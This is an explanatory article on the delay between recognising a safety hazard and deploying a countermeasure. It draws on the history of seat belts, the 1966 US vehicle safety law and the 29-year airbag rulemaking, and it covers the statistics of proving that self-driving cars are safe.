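# The delay between recognising a hazard and deploying a countermeasure

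## What steps lie between noticing a hazard and being protected from it?

The delay between recognising a hazard and deploying a countermeasure is the period when somebody knows that a thing injures or kills, but most of the people exposed to it still have no protection. A countermeasure is any device, design change, rule or practice that reduces a known hazard, such as a seat belt, a cockpit alarm or a patch for a security flaw. In road safety and aviation, the delay has often lasted decades. Medical researchers study the same delay as "time lags", the years between research and its use on patients.

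A hazard continues to harm people until a countermeasure is deployed. In *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or about 100 a day. If a device would prevent one in a hundred of those deaths, each day of delay in deploying it would mean about one more death.

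The safety learning loop is the full path from first noticing a hazard to protecting most of the people exposed to it. It has five stages, and different people do the work in each.

| Stage | The stage ends when | Years in an invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | people able to investigate the hazard have noticed it | 2 |
| Evidence | investigators have shown its size and cause | 4 |
| Remedy | engineers have a fix that works | 3 |
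| Mandate | a rule requires the fix | 5 |
| Uptake | most exposed people have the fix and use it properly | 12 |

In an invented example, sliding doors on delivery vans crush fingers, and the fix is a sensor that stops the door. Hospital staff see the injuries for two years before a regulator hears of them. Investigators need four years to count the injuries and trace them to the door, and engineers need three to build a reliable sensor. The regulator needs five years to write a rule and bring it into force, and van owners need twelve to replace most of the old vans. If each stage starts when the one before it ends, the whole process takes 26 years.

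Stages can overlap, which makes the total shorter than their sum. If the engineers start on the sensor the same day the investigators start counting, their three years fall within the investigators' four, and the total drops to 23 years. If the regulator also drafts its rule during the last two years of the investigation, the total drops to 21. The delay runs from the earliest start to the latest finish, so it can never be shorter than the longest stage. Shortening a stage doesn't always shorten the delay. Once the engineers' work falls within the investigation, building the sensor in eighteen months instead of three years saves no time.

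Overlapping these steps is risky, because engineers who start early may build a fix for a cause that the evidence later rules out. People accept that risk in an emergency. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines why a vaccine might take 17 months when the usual figure for medical research is 17 years, and part of its explanation is that work ran in parallel. The paper also rightly treats some delay as desirable, because a slow trial sometimes catches a harmful remedy.

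Real cases are less orderly than the steps in the table. Some manufacturers fit a device before any rule exists, and some remedies spread without one. Evidence is also gathered twice, once for the hazard and again for the remedy. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a "natural pause" between the first sale of a safety technology and the first sound estimate of its effect on the road, while vehicles accumulate the miles needed for that estimate.

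### Where the clock starts and stops

The length of a delay depends on which events mark its start and end. US rules required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. That was about 46 years after the first patents of the early 1950s, 29 years after the first federal notice in 1969, and roughly 25 years after General Motors sold its first cars with airbags in the early 1970s.

Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that had measured time lags in health research and found few that they could compare, because the papers measured different things at different points. According to *How long does biomedical research take?*, three separate teams each estimated a lag of 17 years, but they had measured different, partly overlapping stretches of the process. Their agreement therefore does not confirm the figure, although policy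 papers went on citing it.

The finishing date is just as hard to pin down. A rule may be in force while few vehicles on the road comply with it, because older vehicles remain in use. The median privately operated vehicle in the United States was eight years old in 2022, according to *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026), a statistical survey by the Federal Highway Administration. A device may also be installed in every car and go unused. So a statement that a countermeasure "took 30 years" is of little use unless it includes both dates and the share of people who were protected at the second one.

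### Which delays people remember

Famous cases tend to be those that took a long time to fix. A hazard that a manufacturer fixes within a year may leave a service bulletin but no lawsuits or hearings, so historians rarely write about it. Suppose there are 100 hazards, of which 80 take two years to fix and 20 take thirty. The true average is 7.6 years. If historians write up half of the slow cases and one in forty of the quick ones, they cover ten slow cases and two quick ones, which average about 25 years.

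The opposite error is also possible. Some hazards have no countermeasure yet, so a researcher who averages only the finished cases may leave out the longest delays. A researcher can avoid both problems by listing the cases before knowing how they turned out (every hazard on which a regulator opened a file in a given year, for example), following all of them, and recording the unfinished ones as "at least so many years". Airbags and seat belts did not enter the literature this way, so their histories are poor evidence of how long the delay is for an ordinary hazard, though they are good evidence of where the years went.

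### Why evidence about rare harms takes so long

Money and goodwill can shorten most stages. When the harm is rare, the evidence stage can be shortened only so far, because investigators must observe enough exposure for the harm to have had a fair chance of happening. The same limit applies later, when they test whether a remedy is safe.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) discuss surgeons who claimed zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A series with no deaths is compatible with a risk above zero. Under the rule of three, which they credit to Hanley, if an event has not happened in n trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, for n above 30.

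Let p be the probability of the event in one trial. The chance of seeing no event in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the value of p at which a clean record has a one-in-twenty chance. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. By this standard, a surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 1%, but not a lower one.

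The same calculation applies to driving if each trial is one mile. NHTSA projects a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025. To show that a new car is no worse than that, its makers need n = 3 ÷ 0.000000011, or about 270 million miles without a death. The average American vehicle covered 11,071 miles in 2024, according to FHWA. At that average, a fleet of 1,000 cars would need about 25 years, and a fleet of 100,000 about 13 weeks.

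Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study. Using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they got 275 million death-free miles, which would take 100 test cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. They note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. That standard would require about 63 million death-free miles at the 2025 rate.

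Even 270 million miles is a best case. A car exactly as safe as the average would, over that distance, meet with three deaths on average, and would have only a 5% chance of getting through with none. A car twice as safe would have about a 22% chance. One death pushes the requirement up to some 430 million miles. And "no worse" is a weak claim; a maker who wants to show that a car is better needs far more driving, as Kalra and Paddock calculated from the human rates of 2013:

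| What the maker wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

For an improvement of 5% in deaths the figure is 215 billion miles.

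It takes much less time to show that a car is seriously dangerous than to prove that it is safe. A car five times as deadly as the average would kill somebody about every 18 million miles, a distance that 100,000 cars cover in six days. But the 13 weeks needed to prove safety are short only because 100,000 households are driving the unproven car. Larger fleets shorten the wait by exposing more people to the risk, and a regulator who insists on proof before sale gives up that option.

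The method also requires independent events and a constant probability, according to the textbook *Statistics for Business*, and real driving does not always meet these conditions. Deaths are not independent, since one crash can kill several people, so the blog Driverless Future argued in 2016 that the RAND study should have counted fatal crashes instead. Doing so would raise the number of miles required by about 9%, based on the blog's totals for deaths and fatal crashes. A constant probability assumes that the car does not change, so a manufacturer that alters the design partway through testing cannot simply add the earlier miles to the later ones.

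Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers on similar roads and in similar vehicles matters more. The national rate mixes motorways with city streets and old pickups with new saloons. NHTSA's 2025 estimates for single states range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so the death-free mileage required would range from about 640 million miles in Rhode Island to 190 million in New Mexico. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study of a self-driving fleet in San Francisco that drove in areas with a lower crash rate than the county average during early testing. After its commercial launch, the expected human crash rate on its routes was over 30% higher than the county average.

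The rule gives a pessimistic bound, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against comparing that bound with ordinary estimates for other products. If two devices have each covered n miles, one with a single death and the other with none, the ordinary estimate for the first is 1/n and the rule's figure for the second is 3/n, so the device with no deaths looks three times as dangerous.

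*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using Bayesian statistics, in which investigators state a prior belief based on what they already know and update it with the data. In the simplest version, prior knowledge worth m death-free miles changes the bound from 3/n to 3/(n + m). If earlier models and laboratory work justify a credit of 100 million miles, only 170 million have to be driven on the road. The required mileage then depends on who sets the credit, and a maker and a regulator will rarely propose the same one.

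Laboratory tests are the main source of early evidence that a countermeasure works. In a crash test, engineers cause the rare event themselves instead of waiting for it to happen on the road. Kalra and Paddock give the curtain airbag as an example: engineers measure how fast it inflates and how well it fills across a range of temperatures and impacts, then crash whole cars. Such testing works for a part with a narrow job and conditions that engineers can list, but it works poorly for a system that does all the driving, since nobody can list everything a driver meets. Tests also cover only the people and positions that engineers thought to include, and early airbags endangered some occupants who were sitting out of position.

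The other way to lower the floor is to count something more common than death. Counting injuries or crashes takes roughly a seventieth of the miles or less, as the table shows. Insurance claims are even more common. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* reports a study by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurers' research body, in which cars with automatic emergency braking had 13% fewer property-damage claims.

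Robotaxis show how much this helps. By the end of June 2026, the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered about 271 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in the calculation above. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data*, a report on the Phoenix fleet, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. It is debatable whether that death should count against the robotaxi, and because only about three deaths would be expected over the whole distance, the answer could decide the result. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to judge fatal crashes separately.

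Evidence on less severe outcomes came much sooner. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers in the same places, based on only about 50 million driverless miles. I trust the direction of that result more than the exact size of the injury reduction, because robotaxis often drive without any occupants who could be injured (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

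Using another measure in place of deaths also assumes that deaths fall as that measure falls. Seat belts don't fit this assumption because they help people survive crashes without changing the number of crashes, so an investigator who counted only crashes would conclude that seat belts did nothing.

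## Did blaming drivers delay safer cars?

From the 1920s to the early 1960s, American road-safety officials tried to prevent crashes and paid little attention to protecting people inside the car when one happened. They believed that careless drivers caused almost every crash, and that the solution was better roads, stricter policing and driving lessons. Engineers meanwhile worked out how to make crashes less deadly, but Congress did not order safety standards for all new cars until 1966. Critics have blamed the focus on drivers for the delay.

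### The careless driver

Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, opened the first national conference on street and highway safety in 1924, and its delegates listed the motor vehicle among eight subjects to study. Vehicle design later fell off the agenda. According to Weingroff's *President Dwight D. Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, the programme that came out of President Truman's 1946 conference covered accident records, uniform traffic laws, school lessons, enforcement, road design, licensing and publicity. Truman's formula was "enforcement, engineering, and education", in which "engineering" meant road engineering.

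The National Safety Council, a private body chartered by Congress, led the campaign, and police and driving instructors carried it out. Car makers also supported it while building bigger and faster cars, because they thought safety didn't sell, as the Federal Highway Administration notes. According to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), most people in the field believed the car was already as safe as its maker could make it. Members of a 1936 conference appointed by President Roosevelt dissented, writing that engineering would protect drivers from their own folly better than law enforcement could. They asked manufacturers to change their designs voluntarily, with little result.

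The death rate per 100 million vehicle miles did fall, from 12 in 1941 to 9.8 in 1946, and federal officials put it at 5.6 in 1956. Truman credited the 1946 improvement to his conference. But he dated the start of the decline to May 1946, the month the conference met, which was too soon for the delegates to have changed laws or roads.

The best evidence was about roads. The Bureau of Public Roads, the federal highway agency, compared accident data from 30 states and found that highways that drivers could enter and leave only at junctions had accident and death rates a third to a half of those on other highways. The evidence for trying to improve drivers was weaker. In a 1959 report to Congress, which the Federal Highway Administration's *The Federal Role in Highway Safety* (2024) summarises, the bureau judged most studies of driver training to be badly designed and found that ordinary licence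 tests had little relation to safety. It also doubted the popular claim that drivers caused nine out of ten accidents.

### The second collision

Injury researchers focused instead on what happens a fraction of a second after a car hits something and stops, when its occupants hit the steering wheel or the windscreen, or fly out through an open door. The public-health physicians William Haddon and James Goddard called this the "second collision". Designers can soften it without knowing why the car crashed.

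Hugh De Haven had survived a plane crash in the First World War and wanted to know why. For a 1942 paper, he studied eight falls of 50 to 150 feet and calculated the forces on each body. In one case, which Madhavan retells in *Applied Minds*, a 27-year-old woman broke through a pine-board roof, landed on her head at 40 miles an hour, and survived with a cut scalp and a fractured neck vertebra.

A body that stops evenly from speed v over a distance d decelerates at v²/2d. From 40 miles an hour, stopping within one centimetre means a deceleration of about 1,600 times gravity, compared with about 200 times over 8 centimetres and about 20 times over 80 centimetres. De Haven concluded that people can withstand 200 times gravity for a moment if the force acts across the body rather than along its length. Padding and belts work by increasing the stopping distance and spreading the load.

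De Haven studied only people who had survived, so his cases show what a body can withstand in good conditions but not how often people survive. A 1963 study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had the same limitation. It examined 137 people who had survived falls and confirmed that some had withstood forces greater than researchers had thought tolerable.

John Stapp, an Air Force medical researcher, tested how animals and human volunteers tolerated deceleration. According to Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation, Air Force rocket-sled tests showed that a person in a proper belt and harness could take a force of up to 4,870 pounds without injury, about 29 times the weight of a 170-pound man.

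Neither De Haven nor Stapp had measured what hurt people in ordinary car crashes. Sergeant Elmer Paul of the Indiana State Police began to record this for fatal crashes in 1949, and De Haven's group at Cornell University expanded the work in 1953. In selected counties of three states, troopers and doctors recorded the vehicle damage and injuries in every wreck for sixty days. The team reported in December 1954 that a fifth of the victims were hurt because they were thrown out, and that ejection more than doubled the risk of a significant injury. Many motorists had believed that being thrown clear would save them. That comparison may overstate the effect of ejection, since doors probably burst open more often in violent crashes.

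Ford's engineers made a tighter comparison in 1955, matching 81 crashed cars with seat belts to 81 without by make, weight, speed and type of impact. They found about 60% less injury in the cars with belts. That is good evidence about injuries, but 81 cars are far too few to measure an effect on deaths.

Haddon, who worked for the New York State health department, fitted this work into a general theory. He borrowed the psychologist James Gibson's idea that only a transfer of energy can injure a living thing, whether the energy is mechanical, thermal, chemical, electrical or radiant. A crash injury therefore came from a dose of mechanical energy, which an engineer could reduce. Haddon also applied a public health rule that measures work better when they don't need people's daily cooperation. Cleaning a city's water, for instance, protects more people than asking each family to boil its own.

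### Ford and the claim that safety doesn't sell

Ford used these ideas in its 1956 models. Stronger door latches, a deep-dish steering wheel and a mirror with plastic backing were standard, while seat belts and a padded dashboard cost extra. Robert McNamara, the vice-president who backed the package, secured a third of an enlarged advertising budget for it. Chevrolet took the lead in sales, and in late January 1956 Ford's top managers ordered a return to styling and horsepower. Many in the industry concluded that safety did not sell cars.

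Ronan examined the sales figures and disagreed. Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while General Motors stayed at 50.8%. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5%, slightly less than the industry's 26.6%. About 11% of Ford's buyers ordered belts and 45% ordered padding, compared with 4% who had ordered power steering in its first year. McNamara told Congress that his suppliers, used to making 50 buckles a month for aircraft, suddenly had to make 1,000 a day.

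These figures make it unlikely that talk of crashes drove customers away. They are weaker evidence of widespread demand for belts, because about nine in ten Ford buyers bought cars without them even after the industry's heaviest safety advertising to date. Shortages explain some of that, but across the industry only 5% to 7% of buyers ordered belts.

General Motors had resisted belts before Ford's campaign began. Its safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, chaired an industry committee that found belts not essential and possibly harmful. He cited a laboratory study in which researchers strapped drugged dogs into a cage with window-washers' belts and dropped it. Ford and Chrysler rejected the findings, and the industry never published them. Ralph Nader, a lawyer who became the industry's best-known critic, later wrote that General Motors executives had pressed Ford to abandon its campaign. His accusation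 remains unproven, and poor sales are enough to explain Ford's decision.

### How Congress came to regulate cars

Doctors had already asked for federal action in November 1955, when the delegates of the American Medical Association called for a national body to approve and regulate car construction. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had chaired New York State's traffic-safety committee, took the argument to general readers in "Epidemic on the Highways" (1959). He mocked the National Safety Council for forecasting 390 deaths over a New Year's weekend, a daily rate about 10% below the ordinary toll. He mainly argued that nobody could control the temperaments of 80 million drivers, whereas "perhaps a dozen persons" controlled car design. But he accepted the story that Ford's safety advertising had hurt its sales.

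Deaths then rose from 38,000 in 1960 to more than 50,000 in 1966. The 1959 federal report had forecast 51,000 deaths for 1975. In 1965 Senator Abraham Ribicoff held hearings at which the heads of General Motors struggled to say how much the company spent on safety research. They first gave $1.2 million, against profits of $1.7 billion, and the company later revised its figure to $193 million. Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published at the end of that year, attacked the Chevrolet Corvair and devoted a chapter to the second collision. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before Ribicoff's subcommittee. The episode badly weakened the industry's resistance.

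Both houses passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously, and President Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966. It required the government to set standards for new vehicles based on test performance rather than a particular design. Time's *Autos Set for Safety* reported that the first standards were due by the end of January 1967 and would apply to 1968 models. Johnson nominated Haddon to run the new agency.

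### How much delay?

The strongest evidence of delay is how long it took to collect reliable data on crash injuries. Aircraft had carried belts since the 1910s, and racing drivers adopted them in the 1920s. Yet Ronan credits the Cornell project with the first statistically valid data on crash injuries, and it began 29 years after Hoover's conference. Officials who thought the driver was the whole problem had little reason to ask which part of the car had injured him. The focus on drivers therefore probably did most of its harm by delaying the collection of this data.

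After 1954 the effect of blaming drivers is harder to separate from other causes. Manufacturers began fitting stronger door latches after Cornell reported on ejection, though no rule required them to, so blaming drivers didn't stop every improvement. Belts took longer. After New York passed a law, manufacturers made belt anchorages standard on 1962 models, and front lap belts followed in 1964, about nine years after the doctors' appeals and two years before the Act. Concern about states' powers was a separate obstacle. As a senator, Truman had failed to pass even a federal law on driver licensing, because members of the House thought it intruded on the states.

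An earlier rule would also probably have achieved less than its supporters imagine. In 1956 Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, bought 39 brands of seat belt and found that 26 did not meet minimum standards. Buckles broke and stitching tore. Basic facts were also in dispute. For 1957, the National Safety Council counted 1.4 million people injured on the roads, while the Public Health Service counted nearly 5 million.

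Ronan estimates that Ford's retreat led to 200,000 deaths over ten years. The figure is based on Ford's estimate that belts would save 20,000 people a year, and it assumes that every car had them at once and every occupant wore them. If all new cars had carried belts from 1956 and owners had replaced their old cars evenly over ten years, an average of half the cars would have had belts, and the total would be 100,000. If only one occupant in five had also buckled up, it would be 20,000. That rate of use is closer to what happened after 1968, when most people left their belts undone. Moynihan cited a Cornell estimate of 5,500 lives a year, which on the same assumptions gives 5,500 over the decade.

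The gains since 1966 don't settle the question either. The Center for Auto Safety (2016), an advocacy group, credits the 1966 laws and the agency they created with averting 3.5 million deaths. Its estimate assumes that the death rate would otherwise have stayed at its 1966 level of 5.50 per 100 million miles. But the rate had roughly halved between 1941 and 1956 without federal vehicle standards, and the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new rules saved few lives, if any. However, the rate in 1966 was about the same as in 1956. Roads and policing had stopped lowering it, at least for a while, during a decade when car makers had a set of tested remedies but left most of them off their cars.

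### The 94% figure

The modern successor to the old claim about nine accidents in ten is that human error causes 94% of crashes. The figure comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), which draws on a survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators went to each scene and normally assigned one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash and often the last failure in a chain. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of cases, to the vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%, and left the rest unknown. *Critical Reasons for Crashes* warns that the critical reason is not meant to be read as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

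Suppose a driver glances at the radio and drifts off a narrow road with no shoulder. A wider road or a lane alarm might have prevented the crash, but the investigator records a driver error. A regulator cannot tell from that record which remedy is cheapest. The largest group of driver errors in the survey, 41%, were failures of recognition such as inattention. Automatic braking, a change to the car, addresses some of them.

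Similar percentages elsewhere come from different definitions. Stanford CIS (2013), a research centre at Stanford Law School, lists a 1980 British study with a figure of 95%, which included pedestrian errors, and a 2001 American study with 99%, which included any driver error that contributed to the crash. Visual Expert, a website on human perception in accidents, quotes David Shinar, who worked on another much-cited American study, as saying that people cite it for the wrong reason. His team had counted accidents that different behaviour would have prevented. By that test, several things can each be necessary to the same crash, so the shares for driver, car and road may add up to far more than 100%.

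All of these figures describe how crashes begin. Haddon and Goddard pointed out that the vehicle is involved in every crash that injures somebody, which can be true even if drivers make the last mistake in 94% of them. Streetsblog's *The 94% Solution* (2020) nevertheless found that safety organisations and the US Secretary of Transportation had used the figure as a statement of cause. One Maine resident cited it to state legislators while arguing that vehicle inspections do nothing for safety. The survey's investigators mostly recorded what they could see from outside the vehicles, such as worn tires, and NHTSA cautions that they may have missed faults inside.

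## Why did airbags take 29 years from first proposal to requirement?

The first federal safety standards required seat belts in new cars, but observers in the late 1960s saw only about one motorist in five wearing a lap belt. Haddon, as head of the agency that became NHTSA, wanted a passive restraint, one that works without any action by the occupant, and the airbag was the most promising. The agency first proposed requiring airbags on 2 July 1969, but the requirement did not cover all new cars and light trucks until 1 September 1998.

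### What the first patents lacked

An airbag is a cushion folded into the steering wheel or dashboard. Sensors measure how sharply the car is slowing, and in a severe crash they set off an inflator that fills the bag with gas. The occupant's head and chest sink into the bag as the gas escapes, which softens the second collision, as padding does.

According to Albaum, John Hetrick filed the first patent for a car airbag on 5 August 1952. He described a cushion that would inflate when the car slowed suddenly. By 1957, Ford's engineers had identified two parts that nobody could yet build: a trigger that could recognise a crash, and a gas supply that could fill the bag within about 40 milliseconds, before the occupant hit the inside of the car. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 54 centimetres in that time. Ford apparently got no further for several years.

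Engineers had a workable gas supply before they had a workable crash sensor. Eaton, Yale and Towne, a parts supplier, began serious work in about 1964, and by March 1966 Ford thought the methods for releasing high-pressure gas were good enough for a joint project. In January 1968 engineers from the two companies described a bag inflated by stored gas that a detonator released, and reported 42 sled tests and one crash into a barrier. They still lacked a sensor that could signal within 20 milliseconds of a crash. General Motors announced a fast sensor in May 1970, though its engineers had yet to prove that it would last, and the company was selling cars with airbags by the 1974 model year. The lack of these parts therefore explains much of the wait before 1969 but only the first few years after it.

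### Where the 29 years went

In 2024, a former director of vehicle safety research at NHTSA divided the 29 years into five periods. Throughout, the dispute was over Standard 208, the federal rule on protecting occupants in a crash.

| Span | Years | Event at the end | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1969 to July 1971 | 2 | NHTSA issues a final rule | Objections to the timetable and tests |
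| To December 1976 | 5½ | Secretary Coleman suspends the requirement | Lobbying, lawsuits and postponements |
| To July 1984 | 7½ | Secretary Dole restores it | Successive administrations reversing each other, then the courts |
| To December 1991 | 7½ | Congress requires airbags by law | Slow growth of demand, and the option of fitting belts instead |
| To September 1998 | 6½ | All new cars and light trucks must comply | Lead time |

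The 1969 notice set a deadline of 1 January 1972. At a public meeting that August, the three largest American manufacturers supported the idea but wanted more time, while Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz ruled out meeting the deadline. Ford's chief body engineer tried to demonstrate an airbag outside the hall, but it failed to inflate. In May 1970 NHTSA delayed the deadline by a year but asked for protection in every seat, in frontal, side and rollover crashes. Even Eaton, which hoped to sell the bags, thought the timetable impossible and advised starting with frontal crashes. General Motors offered its own schedule, ending with airbags in all its cars by the 1975 model year. NHTSA softened the rule in November 1970 and issued another final version in July 1971.

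In 1972 the agency moved the deadline for front seats to August 1975, about a year later than General Motors had said it needed. Manufacturers could no longer fairly complain that they lacked time, but they now opposed the requirement itself. They enlisted President Nixon's White House and went to court, where Chrysler failed to overturn the requirement in 1972. After drivers rebelled against the 1974 ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until its front occupants buckled up, Congress gave itself a veto over any new standard that manufacturers could meet with something other than belts.

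William Coleman, President Ford's Secretary of Transportation, suspended the requirement on 6 December 1976. He accepted that passive restraints were technically and economically feasible but expected the public to resist them, so he proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars to win people over. General Motors' experience seemed to support him. In 1970 the company had forecast a capacity of a million. According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, a 2010 review of airbag injuries, it put airbags in no more than about 10,000 cars as an option between 1974 and 1976, then ended the programme, citing a lack of interest.

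That evidence was weak, though, because sales of an option measure how many people will pay extra for a device that most of them have never seen work, not how many would object to finding it in their car. Douglas Toms, who then ran NHTSA, had refused in 1970 to test airbags as an option because he remembered how few of Ford's customers had ordered belts in 1956.

### The rule that the Supreme Court rescued

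Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, thought the trial unnecessary. In 1977 he issued a new rule that would apply to large cars from the 1982 model year and to all cars by 1984. Congress didn't use its veto, and a federal court upheld the rule. In February 1981, Reagan's Secretary of Transportation, Andrew Lewis, reopened the question because the car industry was in financial trouble, and NHTSA rescinded the requirement later that year. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, counted about 60 rulemaking notices over the life of the standard.

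NHTSA gave a better reason than the industry's finances. The rule let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts, which wrap around the occupant when the door closes. In 1977 the agency expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off. The agency concluded that it could not be sure the rule would raise belt use by even five percentage points, and that the industry would have to spend about $1 billion for a benefit that might be tiny.

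State Farm and other insurers challenged the decision, and the Supreme Court ruled for them on 24 June 1983. American courts can strike down a regulator's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious". Judges applying this test may not replace the regulator's judgment with their own, but they can require the regulator to look at the relevant evidence and explain how it led to the decision. The Court held that the test applies to scrapping a rule as well as to making one, and that a regulator that reverses itself must give a fuller explanation than one that never acted.

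All nine justices found that NHTSA had failed this test on airbags. If detachable belts didn't work, the obvious response was to require airbags alone, yet the agency had not written a sentence about that option. Five justices also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly. A driver who reconnects an automatic belt stays protected until he disconnects it again, so people who wore belts occasionally might wear them much more. The other four thought the agency had explained its doubts adequately. The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA without ordering airbags, and the agency could still have dropped the rule for better reasons.

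The rescission probably delayed airbags less than the dates suggest. If Adams's rule had survived, almost every new car in 1984 would have had an automatic belt, because the 1966 Act let manufacturers choose the design and they chose belts, which were cheaper than airbags. The reversals still did harm by making resistance look worthwhile. *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* (Abeles, 2004) lists manufacturers' belief that they could beat the regulation among their reasons for holding back. By 1981 they had good grounds for that belief, and most of the original airbag suppliers lost interest and left the market.

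### Dole's bargain and the 1991 law

Elizabeth Dole, the next Secretary of Transportation, issued a compromise on 17 July 1984. Manufacturers had to fit passive restraints in 10% of their cars for the 1987 model year, 25% for 1988, 40% for 1989 and all of them after 1 September 1989. But the requirement would lapse if enough states passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. This clause, which Albaum calls the "trapdoor", gave manufacturers who disliked airbags a reason to support belt laws. Too few states passed qualifying laws, so the requirement stayed.

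Whether this was a good bargain depends on how many people a belt law would have persuaded to buckle up. *Airbags*, Mueller's overview for the IIHS, cites NHTSA's estimates that in frontal crashes a lap and shoulder belt cuts the risk of death by 50%, an airbag alone by 34%, and the two together by 61%. If 100 people would die in such crashes with no protection, belt use at the 1983 rate of about 14% of drivers would reduce the deaths to 93. Adding airbags to every car would reduce them to about 62. Belt laws without airbags would match that only if they raised belt use to about 76%. This calculation assumes that people in bad crashes buckle up as often as everybody else, which overstates the benefit of belts.

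Manufacturers then adopted airbags faster than the rule required. Mercedes-Benz had put them in its 1985 models, and Chrysler made a driver's airbag standard in all its 1990 cars and advertised it heavily. NHTSA helped by excusing a manufacturer from protecting the front passenger until September 1993 if it fitted an airbag for the driver. Government crash ratings, belt laws and a publicity campaign had made buyers more interested in safety. Abeles found that the early adopters gained a reputation that helped their marketing as a whole. Manufacturers who had fought the requirement for two decades dropped their opposition, and in December 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags for the driver and front passenger, along with ordinary belts.

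Congress gave manufacturers until September 1997 to install airbags in all new cars and until September 1998 for light trucks. This last delay did less harm than the earlier ones because many new cars already had airbags during it. Still, manufacturers got more than six years to finish installing a proven device, although the 1969 notice had offered them only two and a half years to introduce airbags when the technology was unproven.

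### Which of the manufacturers' objections were right?

Abeles compared three decades of airbag cost estimates and found that manufacturers tended to forecast too high, sometimes deliberately, by assuming small production runs and unusual periods for writing off the investment. Government and safety groups often forecast too low. Costs fell sharply once production grew, manufacturers passed most of them on to buyers, and the effect on total vehicle sales seems to have been negligible. Resistance to the rule therefore kept airbags expensive by keeping production low.

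The record on airbag reliability is mixed. Ford argued in 1970 that airbags needed the reliability of a spacecraft because accidental deployment would be so dangerous, and General Motors argued that only long use of large numbers of production bags could establish their reliability. The reasoning was sound, but in practice airbags deployed in about 96% of a sample of frontal impacts at 30 to 35 miles an hour between 1994 and 2015. The worst failures came long after these objections, when Takata's faulty inflators led to the recall of some 67 million vehicles.

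Ford was largely right about belts. It told NHTSA in 1970 that a belt could protect people who wore it as well as an airbag or better, and that belts would give a comparable benefit if 60% of people with belts wore them. On the later figures, 60% use would prevent 30 of every 100 deaths in frontal crashes, and airbags without belts would prevent 34. Toms had insisted it was beyond scientific dispute that passive restraints were superior, which is not true of an airbag compared with a fastened belt. But he was right about behaviour, because belt use was nowhere near 60% in 1983.

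The airbag's supporters exaggerated too. In 1970, 83 members of Congress signed letters claiming that airbags would save 20,000 lives, and in 1977 NHTSA estimated that passive restraints would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The 1977 figure assumed that many people would have automatic belts and leave them connected. For airbags alone, NHTSA later found that a driver's risk of death fell by 31% in purely frontal crashes but by only 11% across all crashes. Preventing 11% of the 46,300 road deaths in 1982, including those of pedestrians, would have saved about 5,100 people.

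### The deaths that airbags caused

The manufacturers' warnings about injury proved the most important. At a meeting in July 1968, Eaton listed the bag's force on an occupant sitting out of position as a problem to solve. In August 1969 General Motors described a test in which a dummy of a six-year-old was resting against the dashboard when the bag inflated and threw it back with lethal force. Ford found the same danger for a standing child that summer and autumn. Robert Carter, a NHTSA researcher, replied to such fears by citing 40 sled tests in which the worst injury to a human volunteer was a bloody nose, although the volunteers were not children leaning on a dashboard.

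Opening airbags killed two people in the General Motors cars of the 1970s, an unbelted driver who was too close to the bag and an unbelted child who slid forward when the car braked. Manufacturers still sold airbags with the same fault around 1990, partly because of the standard. Toms wanted to protect the 80% of people who wouldn't do anything for themselves, so NHTSA's 1970 proposal called for protection without a belt in a 30-mile-an-hour barrier crash. A bag that has to stop an unbelted adult must open fast and hard, which makes it dangerous to a small person close to it.

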